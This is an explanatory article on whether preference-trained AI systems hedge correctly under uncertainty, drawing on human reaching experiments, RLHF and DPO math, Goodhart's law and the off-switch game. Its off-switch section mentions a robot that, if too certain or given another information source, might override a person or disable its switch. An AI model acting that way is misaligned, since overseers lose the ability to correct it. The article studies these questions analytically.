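# Do preference-trained AI systems hedge when the target is uncertain and some errors cost more?

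## What optimal hedging is, and how preference-trained systems are built

In decision theory, hedging means choosing an action other than the one most likely to be best, because some errors are worse than others. A traveller who expects a twenty-minute drive to the station leaves thirty minutes before the train, since waiting ten minutes on the platform is better than missing the train. The right margin depends on how much worse it is to be late than to wait, and on how unsure the traveller is about the drive. Decision theorists derive it from expected gain, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Hedging in this sense refers to the choice of action, not to vague wording.

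Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face decisions of the same form. A model may be unsure whether an answer is correct, how large a quantity is or what the user wants, and errors in one direction may do more harm than errors in the other, which is called an asymmetric penalty. Developers train these models partly on preferences, collected by having people or other models pick the better of two responses. These choices include no explicit probabilities or costs, so experiments are needed to find out whether the resulting models hedge, and whether they hedge by the right amount. Experiments on human movement provide a standard for the right amount.

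### Pointing beside a penalty region

In 2003 the psychologists Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a green circle on a screen under time pressure, with a red circle beside it or partly overlapping it. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes the design. A touch inside the green circle earned 100 points. A touch inside the red circle lost 100 points in some conditions and 500 in others, a touch in the overlap counted for both, and a touch outside both earned nothing. The circles had a radius of about 9 mm, and their centres were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart. Combining the three distances with the two penalties gave six conditions.

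Fast reaches scatter around the point aimed at, so a person can choose only where to aim. When the red penalty circle is close, aiming at the centre of the green circle incurs many penalties, but aiming too far from the red circle often means missing both. The aim point with the highest expected gain is off-centre, on the side away from the red circle, and its position depends on the payoffs, the layout and the person's scatter. Participants shifted their aim as the payoffs changed, and their winnings were 92.0% to 106.9% of the amount predicted for an optimal aim (a lucky participant can exceed 100%).

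Winnings measure aim only indirectly. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared the aim points themselves. Regressing adults' actual aim points on their optimal ones gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 0.01, where perfect agreement would give 1 and 0. *Planning Rapid Movements to Maximize Gain in Scenes with Multiple Regions* tested people with several reward and penalty regions on the screen at once. Five of six participants still earned amounts indistinguishable from the optimum, although their aim points deviated slightly from the predictions.

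A stricter test changes the uncertainty and keeps the payoffs fixed. Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Compensation for Changes in Task-Relevant Movement Variability*, artificially increased the variability and concluded, as the title says, that people compensated optimally. Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, tested uncertainty about timing. Their five participants, one of them an author, earned 12 points for reaching the screen within a time window and lost 36 for arriving on the penalised side of it, which was early in some conditions and late in others. The experimenters also added random noise, with a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, to the arrival times. A model of a person who allows for all of this noise fitted the data better than five models of people who ignore or misjudge part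 of it, at odds of nearly 15 to 1 against the five combined. Participants might have reached the same averages by trial and error, so Hudson and colleagues simulated a learner that worked this way. It reached about the right average times, but with more scatter than the participants showed, which suggests that people planned from some knowledge of their own noise.

People came less close to optimal hedging in a study of eye movements. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) had 120 students look at a bar with a reward half and a penalty half. Both payoffs grew towards the middle, and the penalty was twice the reward. In a second block, the experimenters added noise to the feedback about where each glance had landed, which moved the best landing point 0.24 to 0.28 degrees further from the middle. Participants shifted in the right direction,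 but by only 0.09 degrees on average. Wolf and colleagues put this at about 25% of the required shift, though these averages give about a third. The instructions had stressed that the second block used a different algorithm to compute gaze position, so some participants may have blamed the equipment for the extra error. Wolf and colleagues write that there is no consensus on whether people can optimise their movements in this way.

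Good earnings also don't show that people know exactly how their touches scatter. Zhang and colleagues simulated a participant in the 2003 task who knows how widely her touches scatter but wrongly assumes that they fall evenly over a disc, when they bunch around the aim point. Her aim was off by less than a millimetre on average, and she still earned 97% of the maximum. The researchers also trained 18 people on the touch screen and then asked which of two targets would be easier to hit. Eight chose as if they were comparing the targets' areas, which amounts to assuming far more scatter than they had. Of the other ten, eight treated their scatter as round, although everyone's was taller than it was wide. Ota and Maloney (2024) make the same point about decision rules in *Dissecting Bayes*. Simple rules of thumb can come arbitrarily close to optimal earnings, and in their experiments a rule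 based on a single extreme data point described people better than the full calculation did.

For language models too, a total score near the maximum is weak evidence of hedging. How far the choice moves when the penalty or the uncertainty changes is better evidence. The human standard also varies with the kind of task. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008) observed in *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* that people often misrepresent probabilities in traditional economic experiments. A test that gives a language model its payoffs in words resembles those experiments more than pointing tasks.

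### The best aim point

On a line, the pointing problem has an exact solution. Put the edge shared by the penalty region and the target at 0, and let the target run from 0 to w. A landing inside the target earns 1, a landing anywhere to the left of 0 costs λ, and a landing beyond w earns nothing. The agent aims at a point a, and its landings follow a normal distribution around a with standard deviation σ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of landing left of 0 is Φ(−a/σ) and the chance of landing left of w is Φ((w − a)/σ). The expected gain is therefore

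EG(a) = Φ((w − a)/σ) − (1 + λ) Φ(−a/σ).

The factor 1 + λ arises because a landing left of the edge both forgoes the point for a hit and costs λ. Moving the aim to the right makes the penalty less likely and an overshoot more likely. These two effects balance where the density of landings at w equals 1 + λ times the density at 0. Taking logarithms of the two normal densities and solving for a gives

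a* = w/2 + σ² ln(1 + λ)/w.

The term w/2 is the centre of the target, and the rest is the hedge. Without a penalty, the logarithm is zero and the agent should aim at the centre. For a target of width 2 and a penalty of 5, an agent with σ = 1 should aim at 1.90, almost at the far edge, and an agent with σ = 0.5 should aim at 1.22. With a penalty of 7 and σ = 1, the best aim is 2.04, which is outside the target. Hudson and colleagues point out that the same can happen in their timing task.

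The hedge grows with the square of the noise but only with the logarithm of the penalty, so misjudging the noise and misjudging the penalty have very different effects on an agent's expected gain. Suppose an agent's true noise is 1 but it acts as if the noise were 0.5. It aims at 1.22, shifting only a quarter as far as it should. Its expected gain is 0.12 per attempt, compared with 0.37 at the best aim point and a loss of 0.11 at the centre. An agent that knows its noise but takes the penalty to be 2.5 when it is 5 aims at 1.63 and still has an expected gain of 0.33. In this example, the agent loses about a tenth of its possible gain by underestimating the penalty by half, and two thirds by underestimating its noise by half. The participant whom Zhang and colleagues simulated lost little by being wrong about the shape of her scatter because she was right about its size.

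### Answering, abstaining and choosing a number

Most tests of language models offer no line to aim along. In one common form the model either answers a question or abstains, for instance by replying "I don't know". Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer lose λ and an abstention earn 0. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected gain of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only when

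p > λ/(1 + λ).

This confidence threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. The rule goes back to work on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described an optimal rule for rejecting an input, which means leaving it unclassified. The system rejects an input whenever no class reaches a set probability, and no other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate.

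Chow's result assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the system's estimates of those probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, with a penalty of 3, a model that is 90% confident will answer. If such answers are right only 70% of the time, the model loses 0.2 points per question on average and would have done better not to answer.

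Other tasks ask for a number. A shop must decide how much stock to order before it knows the demand, a problem that researchers have since put to both people and language models. Let each unit ordered in excess cost c_over and each unit of unmet demand cost c_under. Raising the order by one unit saves c_under if demand turns out higher and wastes c_over if it does not, so the shop should keep raising the order until the two expected amounts are equal. At that point

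P(demand ≤ order) = c_under/(c_under + c_over).

The best order is thus a quantile of the shop's probability distribution over demand. It is the median when a missing unit and a surplus unit cost the same. If a missing unit costs five times as much as a surplus one, the best order is the quantile at 5/6, which is also the confidence threshold for a penalty of 5. For a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, that is about 110. A shop that mistakenly believes the standard deviation is 5 orders about 105, which is half the right adjustment. Underestimating the uncertainty shrinks the hedge less here than in the pointing task because the hedge grows with σ rather than σ².

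### Measuring whether confidence is accurate

All three rules take a probability as input, so how well they work depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own uncertainty. Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence. Researchers commonly measure calibration in two ways.

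Expected calibration error sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A perfect score is zero. The Brier score, for which lower is also better, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of being right and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

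A low calibration error does not by itself show that a model has what it needs to hedge. Suppose two models each get 60% of the questions right. The first reports 60% confidence every time. The second reports 90% on half of the questions and is right on 90% of those, and reports 30% on the rest and is right on 30% of those. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.15, because the Brier score also measures how well a model tells its good answers from its bad ones. Under a penalty of 3, the first model never reaches the confidence threshold of 0.75, so it answers nothing and scores zero. The second answers half of the questions and averages 0.3 points per question overall.

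### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model starts as a network trained to continue text, which developers then refine in several stages. The standard method for learning from preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example responses. They then collect comparisons between pairs of its responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score well. *Relax* (2026), which presents software for this kind of training, credits OpenAI's InstructGPT with showing that the method was practical at scale.

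The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives two responses to the same prompt the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes this procedure as typical. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Economists use the same family of formulas, known as logit models, to infer what consumers value from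 their choices.

In the last step the policy does not simply maximise the score. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two and weighted by a number β. This KL penalty preserves abilities from earlier training and keeps the process stable. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form. Each response gets

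(starting probability × exp(reward/β))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.

The formula implies that a failure to hedge can come from a strong KL penalty as well as from a faulty reward or overconfidence. Suppose that a model's best guess is right 60% of the time, that training gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 3 for an error, and that the starting model guesses 90% of the time. Guessing has an expected reward of −0.6 and abstaining has a reward of 0, so the model should abstain. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy abstains in 98% of cases. With β = 1, it abstains in only 17%. The reward is correct in both cases, but the stronger penalty keeps the second policy close to the starting model, so it still guesses most of the time.

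Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same kind of policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of (trained probability/starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. This shared term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains can be fitted directly to the comparisons. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, states the resulting objective. Training on it makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. Since both methods use the same choice formula and KL-regularised optimum, DPO has no separate place where a developer could enter the cost of an error, so anything the model learns about stakes has to come from the comparisons.

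Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference score with a score from a checker. *Replacing Multi-Step Assembly of Data Preparation Pipelines with One-Step LLM Pipeline Generation* (2026) defines the checker as an automated, deterministic function that tests whether an output meets a well-defined criterion, such as a program passing its tests. *Relax* cites DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as showing that such rewards alone can bring out step-by-step reasoning. In the simplest version, the checker returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. An abstention then scores the same as an error, so λ is 0, the confidence threshold is 0, and a guess never scores lower than "I don't know". A developer who wants the model to abstain has to change that scoring.

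### Where the penalty enters

A developer can introduce a penalty for wrong answers at different points, and each requires something different of the model. One option is to put it into the training reward, for example by deducting three points for every wrong answer. Training then makes the model abstain more often on questions like those it tends to get wrong. The trained model need not represent the penalty at all. It may only have a fixed tendency to abstain that suits a three-point penalty, in which case it will abstain too often when errors do little harm and too rarely when they do severe harm.

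A user can also state the penalty in the prompt, for example that a wrong answer loses three points, or nine. The model then has to combine that number with an estimate of its own chance of being right, and behave differently when the number changes, so a fixed habit is not enough. The pointing experiments are an example of this case, since the experimenters stated the payoffs and changed them between conditions.

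In ordinary use, people don't state a penalty for each error. Someone asks how long to allow for the drive to a train, and the model has to infer that arriving late is worse than arriving early. This requires everything that hedging against a stated penalty does, plus some knowledge of what the user stands to lose. A model could pass a test with stated penalties and still fail here because it never considers which error is worse. A model could also answer the train question well but fail the test, if it has learned the custom of advising people to leave early for trains but can't calculate with an unfamiliar penalty.

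Assistants are trained with a mixture of methods, which makes it harder to explain what a finished model does. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the training of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Llama as a combination of RLHF, DPO, fine-tuning on selected samples and RLVR. This is a general account, not a developer's own record, but if it holds for most current models, their behaviour reflects both preference training and verifiable rewards. A model that guesses too readily may have learned to do so from raters who liked confident answers, from a checker that gave no reward for abstaining, or from its pretraining text. To separate these explanations, researchers have to put the same questions, with the same penalties, to versions of one model saved before and after each kind of training.

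## When uncertainty about the goal makes hedging the best policy

People in the pointing experiments knew what each circle was worth and were unsure only where their finger would land. A language model may also be unsure which goal to serve. For example, someone who asks for a shorter report may want fewer pages or fewer topics. An agent that maximises expected gain will sometimes hedge between the possible goals and sometimes pursue only one, depending mainly on how the value of each goal grows with the effort put into it.

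### Backing the likelier goal outright

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares that can stay put or move one square each turn. It has two candidate reward functions. One gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns the left-hand goal a probability of 50.1% and can never find out whether that goal is correct. The expected reward per turn is 0.501 on the left square, 0.499 on the right and 0 in the centre. The best policy is therefore to go left and stay there, although the robot is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

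Armstrong argues that backing the likelier goal outright is fair to both goals. Someone who cares only about the right-hand square, but does not yet know which goal the robot will find more probable, would also want this policy, because a robot that shuttles between the squares wastes turns in the middle. They would object only after learning the probabilities.

The result follows because expected gain weights each goal's value by its probability and adds them up, which produces a single average goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as well known that an agent unable to learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain that this average was its goal. The agent therefore compromises only when the average goal favours a compromise.

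### Splitting a budget

Suppose an agent gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and goal B a probability of 0.4, and has one unit of money to divide between them. If it spends x on A and value is proportional to spending, its expected gain is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is highest at x = 1, so all the money goes to A. Now let value grow with the square root of spending, so that early spending does more good than later spending. The expected gain becomes

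0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x).

The agent should move money towards A until a little more spending adds the same expected value on either goal, which happens when 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x/(1 − x) = 2.25, so the best policy is to spend about 69% of the money on A and 31% on the other goal. The expected gain is then 0.72, compared with 0.60 for spending everything on A and 0.71 for an even split.

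The calculation multiplies each goal's probability by its stakes, so if success at B is worth twice as much, B's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The table gives the best share for A under four assumptions about how value grows.

| How value grows with spending | Equal stakes | B worth 1.25 times as much | B worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Spending to the power 0.9 | 98% | 86% | 5% |
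| Square root | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Logarithm | 60% | 55% | 43% |

If value is proportional to the money spent, the agent spends everything on A until B is worth 1.5 times as much, then switches entirely to B. The more sharply returns diminish, the more evenly the agent splits its money and the more gradually it shifts that money as the stakes change.

Armstrong shows that even weak diminishing returns stop the robot from settling on one square. If the reward for another turn on a square is 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often, whatever the probabilities, but it can spend far more turns on one than the other. With probabilities of 0.6 for the left square and 0.4 for the right, and ignoring travel and discounting of later rewards, the next turn has the same expected reward on either square after about 1,650 turns on the left and 100 on the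 right.

Hedging can also be the best policy without diminishing returns if some action serves both goals fairly well. Armstrong adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and another with these rewards reversed. If the robot assigns the left-hand goal a probability of 50.1%, the first compromise square has an expected reward of 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square. It remains the best choice until that probability reaches 62.5%. Replying "I don't know" is a similar compromise for a model that is uncertain of the answer.

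### A true goal that the agent underrates

Armstrong's fairness argument assumes that the true goal is as likely as any other to be the agent's favourite. Designers often have reason to expect that it is less likely, because what people want is complicated, and a learning method that favours simple explanations will give a crude substitute more probability than the true goal. Suppose that B is the true goal in the square-root example and that the agent gives it a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.4. B's share of the budget falls from 31% to 0.3%, or to zero if B is missing from the agent's list of candidates.

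Armstrong writes that following the agent's probabilities would be foolish in this situation. He says the designer should find a way to make the true goal more probable or, failing that, force the agent to treat the candidate goals more evenly. The designer should also put the goals on a common scale, he adds, because otherwise the agent will focus on whichever one is easiest to push to an extreme value.

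### Whether a Bayesian agent escapes Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Exam marks, for example, indicate what students know until students have strong enough reasons to cheat. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They trained agents on a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

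The simplest form of the law applies even when no one games the proxy. If a proxy equals the true value plus random error, the action with the highest proxy score probably scored high partly because the error was in its favor. A Bayesian agent, which updates probabilities on evidence, can correct for this. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bold action scores 3 on a measure whose error has a standard deviation of 2, and a familiar action scores 2 on a measure whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are also normal, the expected true value is 0.6 for the bold action and 1.6 for the familiar one, so the agent should choose the familiar action. If it wrongly believes that both errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, it expects 2.4 from the bold action and chooses it.

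In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong proposes giving the agent this kind of knowledge about its own goal. He imagines a robot that loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. With no other instructions, it drives over the vases in its way. The designers then specify that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, each at a tenth of the baby's value. The robot now loses 1.67 points in expectation for running over an object, so it should accept one extra turn to spare an object, but not two. Its best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects. If people value one object in three, the expected loss doubles and the best route crushes only one.

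The detour depends on the direction of the expected error. If an unfamiliar object were equally likely to earn 10 points for being crushed or for being left intact, the two possibilities would cancel out and the robot would drive straight on. Armstrong suggests that an agent could also learn the direction from its designers' past estimates. If they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, revising the estimate each time after some damage, the agent can infer that the latest estimate is still too low.

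His earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* applies the idea to a budget of 1,000 units with roughly square-root returns. An agent that knows of five things people care about spends 200 units on each. If it also knows that people care about 100 of 1,000 other things, but not which 100, the rule from the two-goal example gives a third of the budget to the original five and two thirds to the other thousand. In Armstrong's version, some of the thousand need 40 times as many units to improve, and an agent that maximises the average almost ignores them. If the designers instead measure success by the worst-served thing that people care about, the agent improves those too.

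In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski replied to Armstrong by questioning why a weighted mixture of slightly wrong goals should be safe to optimise if optimising just one is dangerous, since the mixture is itself a slightly wrong goal. A prior can also be biased, and Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that the agent will notice that its estimates are regularly too high. The usual guarantees assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, which is hard to defend when the world is far more complicated than any model the agent can hold.

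Demski adds that including the true goal may not be enough to protect it. Any goal with less than half of the probability can get its worst possible outcome if the other goals gain enough from it. Suppose an agent gives five goals a probability of 0.2 each. One action scores 1 on four of them and −2 on the fifth, for an expected gain of 0.4, while a moderate action scores 0.3 on all five. The agent chooses the first action because its expected gain is higher, even though the fifth goal may be the true one. Demski concedes that plausible goals will usually overlap, since they all have to fit the same evidence about people, but he doubts that they will still overlap under a powerful search for extreme outcomes.

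Wei Dai pointed to the same gap in a comment on Armstrong's proposal. He asked how the agent would discover the mistake if its designers were certain that some kind of computation had no value, when in fact it was terrible. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was more an aspiration than a worked-out method. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he accepted that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the agent's goal omits something important. For example, an agent told to care only about world GDP and human survival has no reason to protect human happiness.

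The two positions rest on different assumptions about the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are calibrated and include the true goal, maximising expected gain is the best the agent can do. Demski doubts that designers can count on this. The *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, draws the same distinction in its discussion of soft optimisation, the study of agents that deliberately stop short of maximising. The team writes that a Bayesian agent with ideal beliefs avoids Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allows, but that an agent with estimated beliefs maximises a proxy for the ideal calculation, so the law applies to that proxy.

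In one of the team's simulations, each action's proxy score contained a random error whose size varied between actions. Very high scores came mostly from actions with large errors, so their expected true value was closer to the average, and actions with moderate scores were the better choice. An agent that knows how the errors vary can recognise this, while an agent that assumes equal errors will pick the highest score. Reward models are also proxies whose errors vary, and some training methods subtract a penalty where their scores are uncertain.

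### Avoiding terrain that the designer never considered

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built an agent that treats its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer writes a reward with a particular training environment in mind. The agent assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and k is larger the more competent the agent takes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

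In their example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map contains no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore leaves the robot uncertain about lava. When lava appeared on the test maps, a robot that took the reward literally often drove through it, while a robot that reasoned about the designer tended to go round it. This worked even when lava had no label and the robot saw only 50 numerical features of each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The other robot faced a harder inference because it had to find a reward on the raw features that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work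 out how uncertain that reward was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues produced this caution by having the robot sample possible rewards and choose the route whose worst case was best. They explain in an appendix that planning for expected reward would have ignored the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is zero and the shortcut looks harmless. A robot maximising expected reward would avoid lava only if lava's average value were negative. If +1 and −10 were equally likely, for instance, the average would be −4.5.

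Worst-case planning has drawbacks. The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something as valuable as a giant pot of gold. Its choices also depend on which outcome is assigned zero reward, so the designer must supply a reference point. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan, including assuming the worst case for each state or for the whole route. Comparing each option with typical training conditions worked best in the original experiments. The method can also fail if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features the robot records, or if the designer makes systematic errors the formula does not account for.

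Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops training before any plausible true reward starts to fall, given a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. In their simulations, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer sets the limit too low, the agent may do as badly as one that optimises the proxy without restraint. In a 2021 post, Armstrong objects to worst-case rules on principle because they may sacrifice almost anything to avoid a tiny risk. He argues that anyone who can say why caution is needed can quantify the danger and include it in the expected gain.

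### Deferring to a person

Uncertainty about the goal has a larger effect when the agent can learn more before acting. Rohin Shah made this point in a comment on Armstrong's robot, which cannot learn, and Armstrong agreed. The off-switch game is a simple model of an agent that can learn from a person. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

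Suppose the action's value, U, is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the person knows the true value and always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of 8, because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

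People make mistakes, and the case for waiting then depends on how uncertain the robot is. If the person in this example decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should wait as long as the person errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only for someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting is best when

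σ² × (average responsiveness) > |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

Responsiveness is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Someone who presses the switch at random has a responsiveness of zero, and the robot gains nothing by waiting for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

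In later work, the outcome still depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in which a robot that is too certain may override a person it considers irrational, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, uncertainty is not sufficient, as the error rates above show.

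The original result also assumes that the robot makes only one decision and can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants gives it more reason to wait but lowers the value it produces, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

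### When expected gain predicts a shift

A tester has to check that the best action changes before drawing conclusions from a model's failure to shift. In the budget example with proportional value, an agent that changes nothing when B becomes 25% more valuable is behaving correctly. An agent maximizing expected gain should shift only if the new stakes are large enough to change which option is best, or if returns diminish so that the best split changes gradually. In a task with a few fixed replies, hedging can be the best policy only if one of them is a tolerable compromise, such as abstaining or asking a question of a user whose answer will be informative.

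To hedge well, the system must also give a realistic probability to the goal for which errors would be most serious, since a goal it has ruled out cannot affect its choice, however high the penalty. It must measure the possible losses on a common scale. And it must act on the average of those losses, weighted by probability, because a system that pursues only the most likely goal ignores the stakes even if its probabilities are perfect.

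A system can shift its behavior in the right direction without maximizing expected gain. The lava-avoiding robot stays away as long as one of its sampled rewards makes lava terrible, whereas an expected-gain agent takes the shortcut once the danger is unlikely enough. To tell the two apart, a tester has to hold the penalty fixed and lower the probability of the penalized outcome.

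## What pairwise comparisons record about stakes

A system can compare the sizes of possible losses only if its training data contain some information about them, and most preference data contain very little. A person who compares two responses records only which one is better, so the record is the same whether the worse one contained a clumsy sentence or dangerous advice. The information that one error is much worse than another can therefore be lost before policy training begins.

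### How a large loss becomes one vote

Suppose response A is worth +1 to 70% of users and −5 to the other 30%, while response B is worth 0 to everyone. A's expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so B is the better reply to a user whose group is unknown. But if each user votes for the response that serves them better, A wins 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces that share when A's score exceeds B's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With a KL weight β of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy chooses A about 4,800 times as often as B.

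This calculation doesn't use the loss of 5, and the votes would be the same if the minority lost 0.1 or 500. A scores higher whenever more than half of users prefer it, which is the right rule only if losses and gains are the same size. When the choice is between answering and abstaining, this rule implies an error penalty of 1 and a confidence threshold of 0.5. Suppose that raters who know the correct answers compare a model's answers with "I don't know", and that the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, answering gets the higher score, even when the error penalty is 5 and the threshold should be 0.83.

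Pairwise comparisons can leave out how much worse one response is than another, even when everyone agrees on which is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always pick the best available model if its data show only which response is better. Their proof uses two models, each of which is better on one of two prompts. Two developers could agree about both prompts and still want different models, because they care about different prompts. Their comparison data would be identical, so any method would give them the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of the developers. Training does make such trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

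### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its input leaves out something that affects the votes, such as the voter's identity, the instructions the voter followed or the day of the week. They call this hidden context. Their main theorem is that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each response by its average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

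With two responses, ranking by Borda count is the same as majority voting. With more, the winner also depends on which other responses are included. If we add response C, worth −0.5 to everyone, and response D, worth −1 to everyone, A still wins 70% of its comparisons, because the majority ranks it first and the minority ranks it last. B wins 30% against A and 100% against C and D, which averages 77%. B now has the highest score, although 70% of users still prefer A. B is the better response if the minority loses 5 from A. But the votes would be the same if the minority lost only 1.1, and then A would be better, with an expected gain of 0.37.

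Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count reflects its average percentile in users' rankings of all the responses. A response can't fall below last place, so further harm to people who already rank it last doesn't change its Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by expected gain if users' values for every response are spread in the same way around that response's average. The example breaks this condition because A's value varies widely between users and B's doesn't vary at all. No other method can always recover the ranking by expected gain from such votes.

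Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. They add that discounting extreme values isn't always a fault, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

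### What noisy votes reveal

These results assume that people always vote for what serves them better. The Bradley–Terry formula instead assumes that people make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. If one person repeated the same comparison many times, how often they chose each option would show how much they cared. Under this formula, someone who gains 1 from A chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who loses 5 chooses it 0.7% of the time. Pooling the two groups gives A 51.4% of the votes, so it still wins, but its lead in the score shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.06. Raising the loss from 5 to 500 would only lower A's share to 51.2%, because the minority already votes against it almost every time.

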